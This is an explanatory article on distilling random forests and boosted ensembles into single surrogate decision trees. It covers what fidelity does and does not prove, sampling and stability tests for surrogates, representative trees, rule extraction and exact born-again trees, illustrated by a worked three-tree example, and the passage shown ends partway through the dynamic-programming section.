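# Distilling tree ensembles into single decision trees, and what a faithful surrogate proves about the original model

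## Tree ensembles, surrogate trees and three meanings of faithfulness

A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees. The two main kinds, random forests and boosted trees, are standard tools for prediction from tables of data such as credit records, patient files or survey answers. They predict well but are hard to read. Since the 1990s statisticians have tried to get around this by building one decision tree that imitates the whole ensemble. This is a form of model distillation, which means training a simple model on the outputs of a complicated one. The imitation is called a surrogate, and the model it imitates is the original model. A bank or hospital reads the surrogate to learn about the original model, and how much it can learn depends on what the agreement between the two proves.

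### Decision trees

A decision tree makes a prediction by applying a series of tests. Each internal node compares one feature of the input with a threshold (is the applicant's income above 40,000?), and the result determines which of two branches to follow. The series ends at a leaf, which holds the prediction. This is a class in a classification tree and a number in a regression tree, where it is the average target value of the training cases that reached the leaf. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is a rule of the form "if this and this, then that", so a tree with four leaves can be written as four rules.

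The usual algorithm grows a tree greedily. At each node it tries every feature and every candidate threshold, and keeps the split that leaves the two groups purest. A common measure of impurity is the Gini index, 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of class k among the cases at the node. The index is 0 when all the cases belong to one class and 0.5 when two classes are equally mixed. If a node has five cases from each of two classes, and a split puts four of one class and one of the other on each side, the index falls from 0.5 to 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32 on each side. The algorithm repeats the search on each side until a stopping rule ends it, and it never revises an earlier split.

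People who have never seen a decision tree can usually follow one. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, recalled growing a large tree from Colorado court records to study delays in criminal trials, then explaining it to the assembled judges. One split separated District N, where cases took longer, from the other districts. Breiman did not comment on it, but on his way out he heard one judge tell another that it confirmed an old suspicion about District N.

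Trees are also unstable. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) explain in *Approximation Trees* that the greedy search causes this instability. A small change in the data can put a different feature into a split near the top, which changes everything below it.

### Forests and boosted ensembles

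An ensemble makes use of this instability. Trees trained on slightly different data make different errors, and a vote among many of them can cancel some of those errors. Suppose three classifiers are each right 80% of the time and err independently. At least two of them are right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. Real trees improve less than this when combined because they learn from the same data and share many of their mistakes, so much of the work in building an ensemble is making the trees differ.

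Bagging (Breiman 1994, *Bagging Predictors*) trains each tree on its own bootstrap sample, drawn with replacement from the training cases. Each sample misses roughly 37% of the cases (Cutler 2010, *Remembering Leo Breiman*). The trees then vote on the class, or the method averages their outputs if the target is a number. A random forest also varies the trees by considering only a few randomly chosen features at each node, so that one strong feature cannot dominate every tree.

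Breiman's 2001 article compared forests with single trees on ten data sets, and the forest made fewer errors on all ten. The gain varied widely. Test error fell from 12.4% to 3.4% on a letter-recognition task, from 5.9% to 2.9% on a breast cancer data set, and only from 25.3% to 24.2% on a diabetes data set.

Boosting builds trees in sequence, training each one to correct the errors of those before it. In AdaBoost, the algorithm of Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, each new tree trains on a sample that favours the cases earlier trees misclassified, and the final prediction is a weighted vote. In gradient boosting, each new tree fits the residuals, the gaps between the true values and the ensemble's predictions so far, and the final prediction is the sum of all the trees' outputs. Researchers disagreed about why boosting works so well. Breiman concluded that it beat bagging by further reducing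 variance, the part of the error that comes from chance features of the training sample. Schapire and colleagues replied with examples in which AdaBoost mainly reduced bias, the error a model makes because it is too simple. According to Cutler, Breiman thought their explanation was incomplete.

Tree ensembles no longer lead on every table of data, but they remain competitive. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees, neural networks and TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables, on 1,815 data sets with default settings. Taking the best score from each family, boosted trees came first on 31.6% of the data sets, neural networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. *Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer lead for the newest pretrained models on 153 classification data sets, where the best of them averaged an AUC of 0.908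 against 0.876 for the best boosted trees. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) But the pretrained model took 151 milliseconds on a graphics processor, while the boosted trees took 1.2 milliseconds on one ordinary processor core, so trees can still be a good choice for tasks such as a fraud check that must finish within two milliseconds.

### Why an ensemble is hard to read

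Each tree in an ensemble is readable in principle, but the ensemble as a whole is hard to read because of the number of trees and the way they combine. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, give an example from the 2022 General Social Survey, an American survey with about 4,000 respondents and 15,000 variables. They first predicted household income with a small tree of four rules, which used variables such as the education of the respondent's spouse and the respondent's self-reported social class. On respondents outside the training data, this tree reached an R² of 0.28, meaning that it accounted for 28% of the variation in income. A boosted ensemble of 500 trees, each six levels deep, reached 0.55.

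The ensemble predicts better than a single tree, but it is much longer. A full tree of depth 6 has 2⁶ = 64 leaves, so 500 such trees contain 32,000 rules, each with up to six conditions. A reader can't explain a household's prediction with just one of these rules, because the household falls into one leaf of every tree and its predicted income is the sum of 500 contributions, most of them small. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

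One way to make an ensemble easier to read is to keep its form but use fewer rules. Liu and colleagues extracted ten rules from their 500 trees and still reached an R² of 0.50, which suggests that most of the 32,000 rules added little. Their result is still a weighted sum of rules, so a reader has to add up the ones that apply, whereas a single surrogate tree requires no adding.

### Surrogates and born-again trees

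A surrogate is trained on the original model's predictions instead of the true labels. Zhou and Hooker (2016), in *Interpreting Models via Single Tree Approximation*, describe work by Robert Gibbons and colleagues in which a random forest classified psychiatric patients from their answers to an 82-question survey. The researchers then grew a single tree to imitate the forest. A tree needs only the answers along one path, so the average patient had to answer about seven questions. The original model can make a prediction for any input, including invented patients, so more training data for the surrogate can always be generated. Zhou and Hooker conclude that overfitting, the usual danger in growing a tree on limited data, is not a concern here.

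Distillation doesn't always aim for a readable model. Tanna and colleagues distilled their slow pretrained model into 300 boosted trees purely for speed, and the result was as hard to read as any other ensemble. When the aim is interpretation, close imitation is only one of several goals. In *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023) compared four tree-growing algorithms on criteria including fidelity to the original model, interpretability and stability.

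The name "born again" comes from a 1996 report by Leo Breiman and Nong Shang, *Born Again Trees*. Breiman had just shown how much bagging could improve accuracy, but Cutler writes that he liked the simple structure of individual trees and was not ready to give up on them. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, credit Breiman and Shang as the first to replace an ensemble with a newly built simpler classifier, a single tree grown on data that the ensemble had helped to create. The phrase later moved to neural networks. Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, trained student networks with the same architecture as their teachers and found that the students were more accurate, though no easier to read. Vidal and colleagues applied the name to trees again, but where Breiman and Shang had wanted a tree about as accurate as the ensemble,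 they wanted the smallest exact one, meaning a tree that gives the same class as the ensemble on every possible input.

### A running example

An ensemble small enough to work through by hand makes these differences concrete. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 10, and two classes, 0 and 1. It contains three trees with a single split each:

- Tree A votes for class 1 when x₁ is above 4.
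- Tree B votes for class 1 when x₂ is above 6.
- Tree C votes for class 1 when x₁ is above 7.

Otherwise each tree votes for class 0, and the majority decides.

The thresholds at 4 and 7 cut the x₁ axis into three intervals, and the threshold at 6 cuts the x₂ axis into two. Together they divide the square of possible inputs into six rectangular cells. Each test in the trees has the same outcome for every input in a cell, so the votes and the prediction are also the same.

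| x₁ | x₂ | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C | Votes for class 1 | Majority class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most 4 | at most 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| at most 4 | above 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| above 4, at most 7 | at most 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| above 4, at most 7 | above 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| above 7 | at most 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| above 7 | above 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Trees A and C both vote for class 0 when x₁ is at most 4 and for class 1 when x₁ is above 7, so x₂ makes no difference in either case. When x₁ is between 4 and 7, A and C disagree, so tree B decides the class, which is 1 only if x₂ is above 6.

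Any tree ensemble with numerical inputs has cells of this kind. Vidal and colleagues count them by adding one to each feature's number of distinct thresholds and multiplying the results. Here that gives (2 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 6 cells. With ten features and nine thresholds on each, it gives ten billion, which is too many to list in a table.

### What "faithful" can mean

A simple surrogate for the example ensemble is a tree with one split that predicts class 1 when x₁ is above 7 and class 0 otherwise. People who call this tree faithful may be making any of three claims.

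The weakest meaning is that the surrogate agrees with the original model on a sample of inputs. Write F for the original model, T for the surrogate and x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ⁿ⁾ for the sample. Fidelity is the share of the n inputs for which T(x⁽ⁱ⁾) = F(x⁽ⁱ⁾). This calculation doesn't use the true labels, so a surrogate can have perfect fidelity to a model that is often wrong. Fidelity also depends on the sample. The one-split surrogate disagrees with F only in the cell where x₁ lies between 4 and 7 and x₂ is above 6, which covers 12% of the square. Its expected fidelity is 88% on inputs drawn uniformly from the square, but its fidelity is 100% on a test set with no inputs in that cell.

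A stronger claim is that the surrogate is faithful over a stated region R, meaning that T(x) = F(x) for every x in R. The one-split tree is faithful over the whole lower part of the square, where x₂ is at most 6, but not over the square as a whole, because the ensemble assigns the input (5, 8) to class 1 and the surrogate assigns it to class 0. An input on which the two models disagree is called a separating point, and a single one refutes the claim for any region that contains it. Agreement on a thousand inputs may still leave the claim unproven, but agreement on a few can prove it if we know more about the two models. For example, if a surrogate splits only at the ensemble's own thresholds, it is constant inside each cell, as the ensemble is, so six agreeing inputs, one per cell, prove that it is exact.

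The strongest claim, and the hardest to define, is that the surrogate decides for the same reasons as the original model. Furlanello and colleagues remark that papers which distil networks into simpler models often do not define interpretability. The ensemble puts the inputs (8, 9) and (8, 2) in class 1, the first by three votes to none and the second by two to one. A tree that starts by testing whether x₁ is above 7 puts both in class 1 after that single test, and does not record that tree B voted against class 1 on the second. Any exact tree has the ensemble's reasons if a reason is a fact about which changes to the input would change the class, because it computes the same function. But if a reason is a step in the computation that produced the answer, an exact tree can still get the reasons wrong.

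Zhou and colleagues make a related distinction between two uses of a surrogate. If the tree replaces the original model, the path through it is a fair account of how each prediction was made, even if chance partly determined the tree's structure. If the original model stays in use and the tree is there to explain it, they require at least that the explanation be reproducible, so that growing the tree again would give the same one. A tree can closely match the model's predictions without meeting this requirement. Breiman pointed out that among the roughly 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of thirty for a linear regression, many usually come within 1% of the best fit, and each implies a different account of which variables matter.

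Fidelity is the easiest of the three claims to test, because the test requires only a set of inputs and both models' answers to them. Auditors, doctors and loan applicants usually want to know one of the other two: what the original model would do with an untested input, or why it gave the answer it did. The question is when measured fidelity justifies either conclusion.

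## Growing a surrogate tree from the ensemble's answers

The most common way to build a surrogate tree uses only the original model's predictions, so it works for a random forest, a boosted ensemble or a neural network. An analyst chooses a set of inputs, labels each one with the original model's prediction, grows a decision tree on the labelled inputs, and stops or prunes the tree at a suitable size. Unlike the exact trees of Vidal and colleagues, the resulting tree only approximates the original model, and it depends on which inputs the analyst used. Much of the research since 1996 has tried to reduce that dependence.

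### Inputs, labels, splits and stopping

The obvious inputs to label with the ensemble's predictions are its own training cases. They are realistic, but repeated splitting soon leaves too few at each node. If every split divides its cases in half, 1,000 training cases leave only about 31 at a node five levels below the root, so which split looks best there depends heavily on chance. Synthetic inputs remove this limit, but the analyst has to decide how to generate them. Drawing each feature independently is easy but produces combinations that no real case has, such as a five-year-old with a mortgage. Adding a little random noise to real cases keeps most combinations plausible but explores less of the input space. Either way, the surrogate fits the original model best where the generator puts the most points, and it can be badly wrong where there are few.

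The labels can be classes or probabilities, such as the share of trees that vote for a class. This choice can change the surrogate, even in the running example, where tree A splits x₁ at 4, tree B splits x₂ at 6, and tree C splits x₁ at 7. Suppose the inputs are uniform over the square and the surrogate may split only at these thresholds. For each possible split, the tree-growing algorithm computes the Gini index on each side and averages the two, weighting each side by its share of the inputs. It then chooses the split with the lowest average.

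| First split | Classes as labels | Vote shares as labels |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ above 4 | 0.252 | 0.371 |
| x₁ above 7 | 0.199 | 0.376 |
| x₂ above 6 | 0.444 | 0.438 |

With classes as labels, the split at 7 is best by a wide margin, because every input above it belongs to class 1. With vote shares, the split at 4 is best by a small margin. In either case, two more splits make the tree exact. After only one split, the tree that splits at 7 agrees with the ensemble on 88% of the square, compared with 82% for the tree that splits at 4.

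Vote shares carry more information than classes because they distinguish a three-to-none vote from a two-to-one vote. Classes suit an analyst who cares only about the final decision, since a split between unanimous and narrow votes may not change any decision.

The main reason to stop growing a surrogate also differs from that for an ordinary tree: someone has to read the result. A tree with five levels of splits has up to 32 leaves, and one with ten levels has up to 1,024. Ordinary trees stop early to avoid overfitting, which is not a concern for a surrogate because the original model always gives the same input the same label. Further splits usually bring the surrogate closer to that model.

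### Breiman and Shang's manufactured data

In 1996, Breiman and Shang generated new inputs, labelled them with the ensemble and grew a single tree on the result. The ensemble could label any number of inputs, but few would reach any given node low in the tree. According to Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, the method used rejection sampling, which generates points from the whole input distribution and keeps only those that meet the conditions on the path to a given node. If each split halves the points, only one in 1,024 reaches a given node ten levels down, so 100,000 generated points leave about 98 there.

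### TREPAN

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, also from 1996, describes TREPAN, an algorithm that generates points at the nodes where they are needed. Craven and Shavlik designed it for neural networks, but it uses the original model only to label inputs, so it works for ensembles too.

At each node, TREPAN creates synthetic points by drawing a random value for every feature within the conditions on the path from the root. It adds these points to the training cases at the node until there are at least 1,000 in total, so a split near the bottom of the tree uses as much data as one near the top. TREPAN samples each feature from its distribution in the training data, without accounting for relationships between features.

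At each step, TREPAN expands the unfinished node with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is estimated on those inputs. A node that receives 5% of inputs and has 50% fidelity scores 0.025, so TREPAN splits it before a node that receives 20% and has 90% fidelity, which scores 0.02. A node becomes a leaf once TREPAN estimates with enough confidence that nearly all its points belong to one class. In the experiments, growth also stopped once a tree had 15 internal nodes.

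The splits can be more complex than a single threshold. An "m-of-n" split tests whether at least m of n listed conditions hold. The majority vote in the running example is a 2-of-3 split, so one TREPAN node could represent the entire ensemble, although a reader would still have to count votes.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four data sets and compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that grew its trees on the true labels.

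| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 nodes | TREPAN nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

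TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets, though the difference on the promoter data was not statistically significant. The node counts understate the complexity of TREPAN's trees because one m-of-n node can contain several conditions. If we count every condition, TREPAN's trees were much shorter only on the protein-coding data (36 against 155) and slightly or considerably longer on the other three.

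The promoter result also shows that a surrogate can be right when it disagrees with the original model. The tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of the test sequences. Because there are only two classes, exactly one of them was right each time, and their accuracies imply that it was the tree in about 40% of these cases. Even when the tree was right, it failed to describe what the network does.

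### Why a redrawn sample can change the tree

A fixed number of points per node, even 1,000, may not be enough to identify the best split. With vote shares as labels, the running example's split at 4 only narrowly beats the split at 7, 0.371 to 0.376. Both values vary between samples of inputs, so their order can flip. The split at 7 comes out ahead about 38% of the time with 100 synthetic inputs, about 17% with 1,000, and about 0.1% with 10,000. Two analysts using 1,000 inputs each could therefore easily report different first splits for the same ensemble.

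Zhou and Hooker developed a test that sets the sample size. Let D be the difference between the weighted Gini indices of two competing splits on n synthetic inputs. By the central limit theorem D is approximately normal, with a variance of σ²/n, and the sample itself provides an estimate of σ. A second, independent sample would give a difference D* with the same variance, so D* − D has variance 2σ²/n. Given the observed D, the probability that the second sample would reverse the order is about

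Φ(−|D|√n / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This probability is below a chosen tolerance α when

n > 2z²σ² / D²,

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α.

For the vote shares in the running example, D is about 0.0048 and σ is about 0.158. With a tolerance of 10%, z is 1.28 and the test needs about 3,600 inputs. With classes as labels, D is 0.053 and σ is 0.576, so the test needs only about 390. The required number grows with the inverse square of D, so a competitor with a D one tenth as large requires a hundred times as many inputs.

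In practice, a node has many competing splits. Zhou and Hooker add up the reversal probabilities of all of them, which gives an upper bound on the chance that any other split would score better than the current best one in a new sample. They generate more inputs until the sum is below α. To limit the number of candidates, they consider only thresholds halfway between neighbouring values in the training data. If two splits are nearly tied, the procedure could still run almost forever, so they cap the number of inputs and accept the current best split when they reach the cap.

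### Single-tree approximation

Zhou and Hooker built this test into a complete method in 2016. At each node they take the training cases that reached it, add Gaussian noise to generate new inputs, discard any that fall outside the node, and label the rest with the forest's class probabilities. They then run the test and split the node.

One simulation with five features used a forest of 100 trees trained on 1,000 points. Surrogate trees with five layers, counting the root, agreed with the forest on about 95% of new inputs. Raising the cap on inputs per node from 10,000 to 1,000,000 barely changed the agreement, but it made the surrogate reproducible, with all 100 repetitions producing the same tree.

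The method was harder to stabilise on the depression questionnaire that had inspired it, which had 836 patients and 88 questions. The trees agreed with the forest on about 90% of classifications and required at most four answers from a patient. When each split could use up to a million synthetic patients, 92 of 100 repetitions produced the same tree. When the trees grew one layer deeper, the repetitions produced ten different structures, and the most common appeared 68 times. Some splits needed the full million synthetic patients, more than a thousand for every real one.

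In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou and colleagues measured how unstable the usual practice had been. They trained one forest on each of eight data sets and imitated it 100 times in two ways. The first used a single synthetic sample, nine times the size of the training set, for the whole tree. The second applied the test at every node, with a cap of 500,000 inputs. All the trees had six layers, and two counted as the same only if they used the same features and thresholds.

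| Data set | Distinct trees, single sample | Distinct trees, with the test | Repetitions giving the most common tree, with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Car evaluation | 70 | 41 | 13 |
| Climate model | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26 |
| Cardiotocography | 100 | 9 | 68 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 |

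On five of the eight data sets, the single sample never produced the same tree twice. Measuring fidelity would not have revealed this, because trees of both kinds agreed with the forest on roughly 80% of inputs or more, as did an ordinary tree grown on the true labels. An analyst who checked only fidelity would have had no reason to prefer any one of the 100 trees, or to suspect that another run would produce a different one.

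The test controls each split separately, so its guarantee for a whole tree is much weaker. A full six-layer tree has 31 splits. If each had a 95% chance of reappearing, independently of the others, the whole tree would reappear with probability 0.95³¹, or about 20%. At the 10% tolerance that Zhou and colleagues used, the probability would be about 4%. Their results were better than that on every data set, which suggests the bound is conservative.

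They also proposed a statistical rule for when to stop splitting. A forest's predictions depend on its training sample, so a deep surrogate may copy accidents of that sample. Their test draws ten points inside a node and estimates how much the forest's predictions there would vary with a different training sample. It then checks whether the predictions differ by more than this variation would explain. They repeat the check with ten sets of points and average the p-values. If the average is large, a further split probably describes noise.

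They first tried this on 500 simulated data sets in which the true relationship was a single step. The rule allowed the correct first split in 497 of them and never allowed a second. On the depression data, however, every split in the tree had a p-value below 0.00001, and the tree stopped growing because it had reached its maximum depth. A tree of readable size could not show all the real structure in the forest.

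### Testing whole trees

Another drawback of testing one split at a time is that each decision depends on the ones above it. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, compare complete trees instead. They grow 100 candidates on separate synthetic samples and group those that use the same features in the same positions, ignoring thresholds. From each group they take the tree that fits the original model's labels best. They then apply the formula for n to the difference in average loss between these trees, and enlarge the sample until they would probably choose the same group with a new sample.

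They repeated the procedure 100 times for a fixed forest, with three levels of splits and a cap of 100,000 inputs. On mammogram data, the most common tree structure appeared in 44% of runs without the test and 100% with it. On breast cancer data, the share rose from 11% to 94%, while the older split-by-split test reached 14% under the same cap.

The choice is so hard partly because the breast cancer features include the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, and for a roughly round nucleus any one of these almost determines the other two. A tree that starts with radius will make nearly the same predictions as one that starts with perimeter. The test can ensure that a repeated analysis picks radius again, but radius's advantage may be tiny, and the forest may use perimeter just as much. A reproducible first split is therefore weak evidence that its feature matters more to the forest than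 a close substitute does.

The problem gets worse as the tree gets deeper. A tree with three levels of splits has seven splitting nodes, so 30 features can be arranged in 30⁷, or about 22 billion, ways. Most are never serious candidates, but the number of close competitors also grows quickly. At a depth of seven on the breast cancer data, the procedure appeared to add no stability, because it needed more inputs than the computers could handle.

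Drawing each feature independently, instead of adding noise to real cases, produced more stable trees at depth three. Zhou and colleagues note that this wider exploration makes the candidates easier to tell apart, but possibly because of feature combinations that rarely occur in practice. The choice of tree may therefore be more stable because it depends on unrealistic inputs.

These methods all hold the original model fixed. If the bank or hospital retrained its forest on new data, the surrogate could change again, and more synthetic inputs would not prevent that.

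### Active sampling along the tree's paths

TREPAN had solved the shortage of points at deep nodes by treating the features as independent. In 2017, Bastani and colleagues instead fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training inputs, which describes the data as overlapping bell-shaped clusters. Features are independent within each cluster, but the mixture can capture links between them. For example, if older patients form one cluster and younger patients another, each cluster can have its own typical blood pressure.

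This distribution also makes it easy to generate points at a node. The conditions on the path to a node define a box in input space. The algorithm calculates how much of each cluster lies inside the box, picks a cluster with probability proportional to that amount, and draws each feature from the part of its bell curve that satisfies the conditions. Every point lands in the right node, so the algorithm doesn't need rejection sampling. It draws a fixed number of points at each node and always expands the leaf whose best split gives the largest gain.

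Bastani and colleagues proved a convergence theorem for this method. Let T* be the tree that the greedy procedure would produce with unlimited data. For any ε and δ above zero, there is a sample size at which the extracted tree agrees with T* on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs from the fitted distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem does not give the required sample size, and it assumes that no two splits are exactly tied. More importantly, it guarantees agreement only with T*, not with the original model. If the best greedy tree of a given size matches the forest on 85% of inputs, more sampling brings the surrogate closer to that tree, but the surrogate will still disagree with the forest on about 15% of inputs.

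The experiments compared the method with CART, the standard tree-growing algorithm, which draws no extra points. For classification, the measure of fidelity was the F₁ score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed positives and false alarms. The method had higher fidelity than CART on all twelve problems, though often only slightly. For random forests, F₁ rose from 0.945 to 0.957 on breast cancer data, from 0.967 to 0.970 on skin disease data, and from 0.818 to 0.900 on prostate cancer data. The prostate data set was the smallest, with 97 patients, and extra synthetic points should help most on small data sets.

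They also compared the method with Breiman and Shang's born-again trees, giving both the same fitted distribution. The original model was a forest that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features. They extracted ten trees with each method and counted how often two trees had the same feature and threshold at corresponding nodes. With a sample size of 2,000, the share was 52% for the new method and 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000, it was 67% and 25%. The additional data hardly helped born-again trees, as one would expect if few of the new points reached the lower nodes. Even with the new method and the larger sample, a third of the nodes changed from one extraction to the next.

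The diabetes forest was a poor predictor, with an F₁ score of only 0.24 against the true outcomes, so a tree that imitated it closely would accurately describe a model that predicts poorly.

### Choosing or assembling a tree from the forest

A surrogate that learns only from predictions may use splits that appear nowhere in the ensemble. Representative trees avoid this by taking their splits from the forest itself. The most representative tree is the member of the forest with the lowest average distance to all the others. An artificial representative tree is a new tree that combines splits from many members to be as close as possible to the whole forest.

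Both depend on how one measures the distance between two trees. One measure is how much their predictions differ. Another compares which features they use and how near the root they use them. *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation* (Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the second measure in which a feature scores 1 for a split at the root, ½ for a split one level down, ¼ for the next level and so on. Each feature's total is divided by the tree's depth, and the distance between two trees is the sum of the squared differences between their feature scores.

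The two measures can give different answers. In the running example, trees A and C both split once on x₁. The feature measure ignores thresholds, so the distance between A and C is zero and they tie for most representative. By predictions, C is the most representative because it disagrees with the other two trees on an average of 38% of the square, compared with 41% for A and 49% for B. C is also closer than A to the ensemble's vote.

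Representative trees also retain some of the forest's randomness. Even the most representative tree may split first on an irrelevant feature, if the features randomly selected as candidates for the root included no better one. Artificial trees can avoid this by using only features that pass a test of importance.

A single tree may still miss patterns found in only part of the forest. Kronziel and colleagues therefore sorted a forest's 500 trees into one to ten clusters, used one representative or artificial tree for each cluster, and averaged those trees' predictions. They compared the resulting sets of trees with the highest-ranked representative trees chosen without clustering and with randomly chosen trees. All the tasks were regression problems, and they measured fidelity as the mean squared difference from the forest's predictions.

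Larger groups generally matched the forest more closely. In two simulations with 100 features each, most of them irrelevant, artificial trees had the highest fidelity and rarely used an irrelevant feature. On 19 benchmark data sets, however, groups of representative trees usually matched the forest better and predicted more accurately, while artificial trees had fewer leaves. Artificial trees took a median of about 12 minutes to build, compared with less than a second for representative trees, and at least one run exceeded the 15-hour limit on five of the data sets.

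As the groups grew, randomly chosen trees often did about as well as carefully selected ones. This suggests that much of the improvement comes from averaging several trees, which is also what makes the forest accurate. Selection still helps somewhat, since Kronziel and colleagues found that clustering trees by similarity often gave artificial trees higher fidelity than grouping them at random. But a reader of ten trees has to follow ten paths and average the results, which loses the main convenience of a single surrogate. The study also measured only whether predictions were stable, not whether the trees would keep the same structure in a repeated analysis.

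### Extracting rules instead of a tree

Rule extraction also builds its model from the ensemble, but an input no longer follows a single path to its prediction. Earlier methods such as RuleFit, from 2008, break every tree into rules and keep a small weighted selection. They do not shorten the rules, so ensembles of deep trees yield rules with many conditions. RuleFit also slows down when there are many leaves, which in practice limits it to trees about three levels deep.

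Liu and colleagues shorten the rules while selecting them. Every node in the ensemble, including those above the leaves, is a possible endpoint for a rule. Their algorithm chooses a set of endpoints and a weight for each, minimising the squared prediction error plus a small penalty on large weights. It cannot select two nodes on the same root-to-leaf path. A budget limits either the number of rules or their total number of conditions, depending on whether the analyst wants few rules or short ones. An ensemble of 1,000 trees with three levels has about 10,000 possible endpoints, and general-purpose optimisation software performs poorly at that size. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote a specialised algorithm that finds the best solution, and a faster, approximate algorithm for comparing budgets.

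That comparison shows how many rules are worth reading. For an ensemble of 500 trees trained on wind data, accuracy rose steeply as rules were added, up to 16, and very little after that.

Unlike a surrogate, their method chooses weights that minimise error against the true outcomes, and it uses the ensemble only to supply candidate rules. In their income example, the ten rules predicted almost as well as the full ensemble, but the two models may still disagree on particular households, because models with similar overall accuracy can make different errors. An auditor who wants to know what the ensemble would predict for an applicant would have to compare the rules with the ensemble's own answers.

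## Computing the smallest tree that reproduces the ensemble exactly

A surrogate grown from a sample of the original model's predictions may predict differently from that model anywhere outside the sample. Vidal and colleagues avoid this by using the ensemble's trees, which contain every threshold at which its prediction can change. Their algorithm uses these thresholds to build the smallest tree that matches the ensemble's prediction on every input.

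### The problem

Given an ensemble F that takes p numerical features and decides by majority vote, possibly weighted, the task is to find the smallest decision tree T such that T(x) = F(x) for every x in ℝᵖ. T must match F even on inputs that will never occur, such as an applicant with a negative age.

A tree's size can mean its depth (the largest number of tests any input goes through) or its number of leaves (the number of rules someone would have to read). Vidal and colleagues solve the problem for both measures, and for a combination that minimises depth first and leaves second.

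An exact tree always exists, because the ensemble's trees can be stacked. Stacking replaces each leaf of the first tree with a copy of the second tree, each leaf of the result with a copy of the third, and so on. Each path from root to leaf then passes through every tree in the ensemble, so it determines all the votes, and its leaf can hold the majority class. The stacked tree's depth is the sum of the original trees' depths, so the shallowest exact tree is at most that deep.

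In the running example, stacking three trees with one split each gives a tree of depth 3 with eight leaves. Two of these leaves are unreachable because x₁ would have to be both at most 4 and above 7. The other six correspond to the six cells. Stacked trees grow quickly, though. Ten trees of depth 3 would produce a tree of depth 30 with up to 8¹⁰ leaves, or about a billion, so the hard part is finding an exact tree that is small.

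Some ensembles need the full depth. Vidal and colleagues construct one from d single-split trees, where tree i votes for class 0 if xᵢ is at most 0, and d − 1 further trees that always vote for class 1. Class 0 needs d of the 2d − 1 votes, so it wins only if all d features are at most 0. A single tree must test all d features before it can assign an input to class 0, so its depth must be at least d, the sum of the original trees' depths. Vidal and colleagues expect such cases only in ensembles designed for the purpose.

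### Cells and regions

The smallest exact tree needs no thresholds beyond the ensemble's. Suppose an exact tree for the running example splits x₁ at 5, between the ensemble's thresholds at 4 and 7. If we move this split to 4, inputs with x₁ between 4 and 5 follow the same path as inputs just above 5. Those inputs lie in the same cell and have the same class, so the tree is still exact. We can therefore search only the ensemble's thresholds and treat each cell as a single unit.

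As before, the number of cells is the product ∏ⱼ (hⱼ + 1), where hⱼ is the number of distinct thresholds on feature j.

The algorithm works with regions, which are boxes made of one or more neighbouring cells. Every node of a decision tree corresponds to a region, because the tests on the path to it restrict each feature to a range. Along feature j, a region covers an unbroken run of the hⱼ + 1 intervals between thresholds, and there are (hⱼ + 1)(hⱼ + 2)/2 ways to choose where the run starts and ends. The number of regions is therefore

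∏ⱼ (hⱼ + 1)(hⱼ + 2)/2.

In the running example, x₁ has three intervals, which give six runs (three of length one, two of length two and one of length three). The two intervals of x₂ give three runs, so there are 6 × 3 = 18 regions. The earlier case, with ten features, nine thresholds on each and ten billion cells, has about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ regions.

### The recursion for depth

Let Φ(R) be the depth of the shallowest tree that is exact on region R. If all the cells in R have the same class, a single leaf is enough and Φ(R) = 0. Otherwise the tree has to start with some split, which divides R into two smaller regions R₁ and R₂. The best tree with that first split uses the shallowest exact tree on each side, so its depth is one more than the deeper of the two. Taking the best first split gives

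Φ(R) = min [1 + max(Φ(R₁), Φ(R₂))],

where the minimum is over every feature and every ensemble threshold that passes through R.

This is dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving smaller ones and storing their results. Many sequences of splits lead to the same small region, but the algorithm has to solve it only once.

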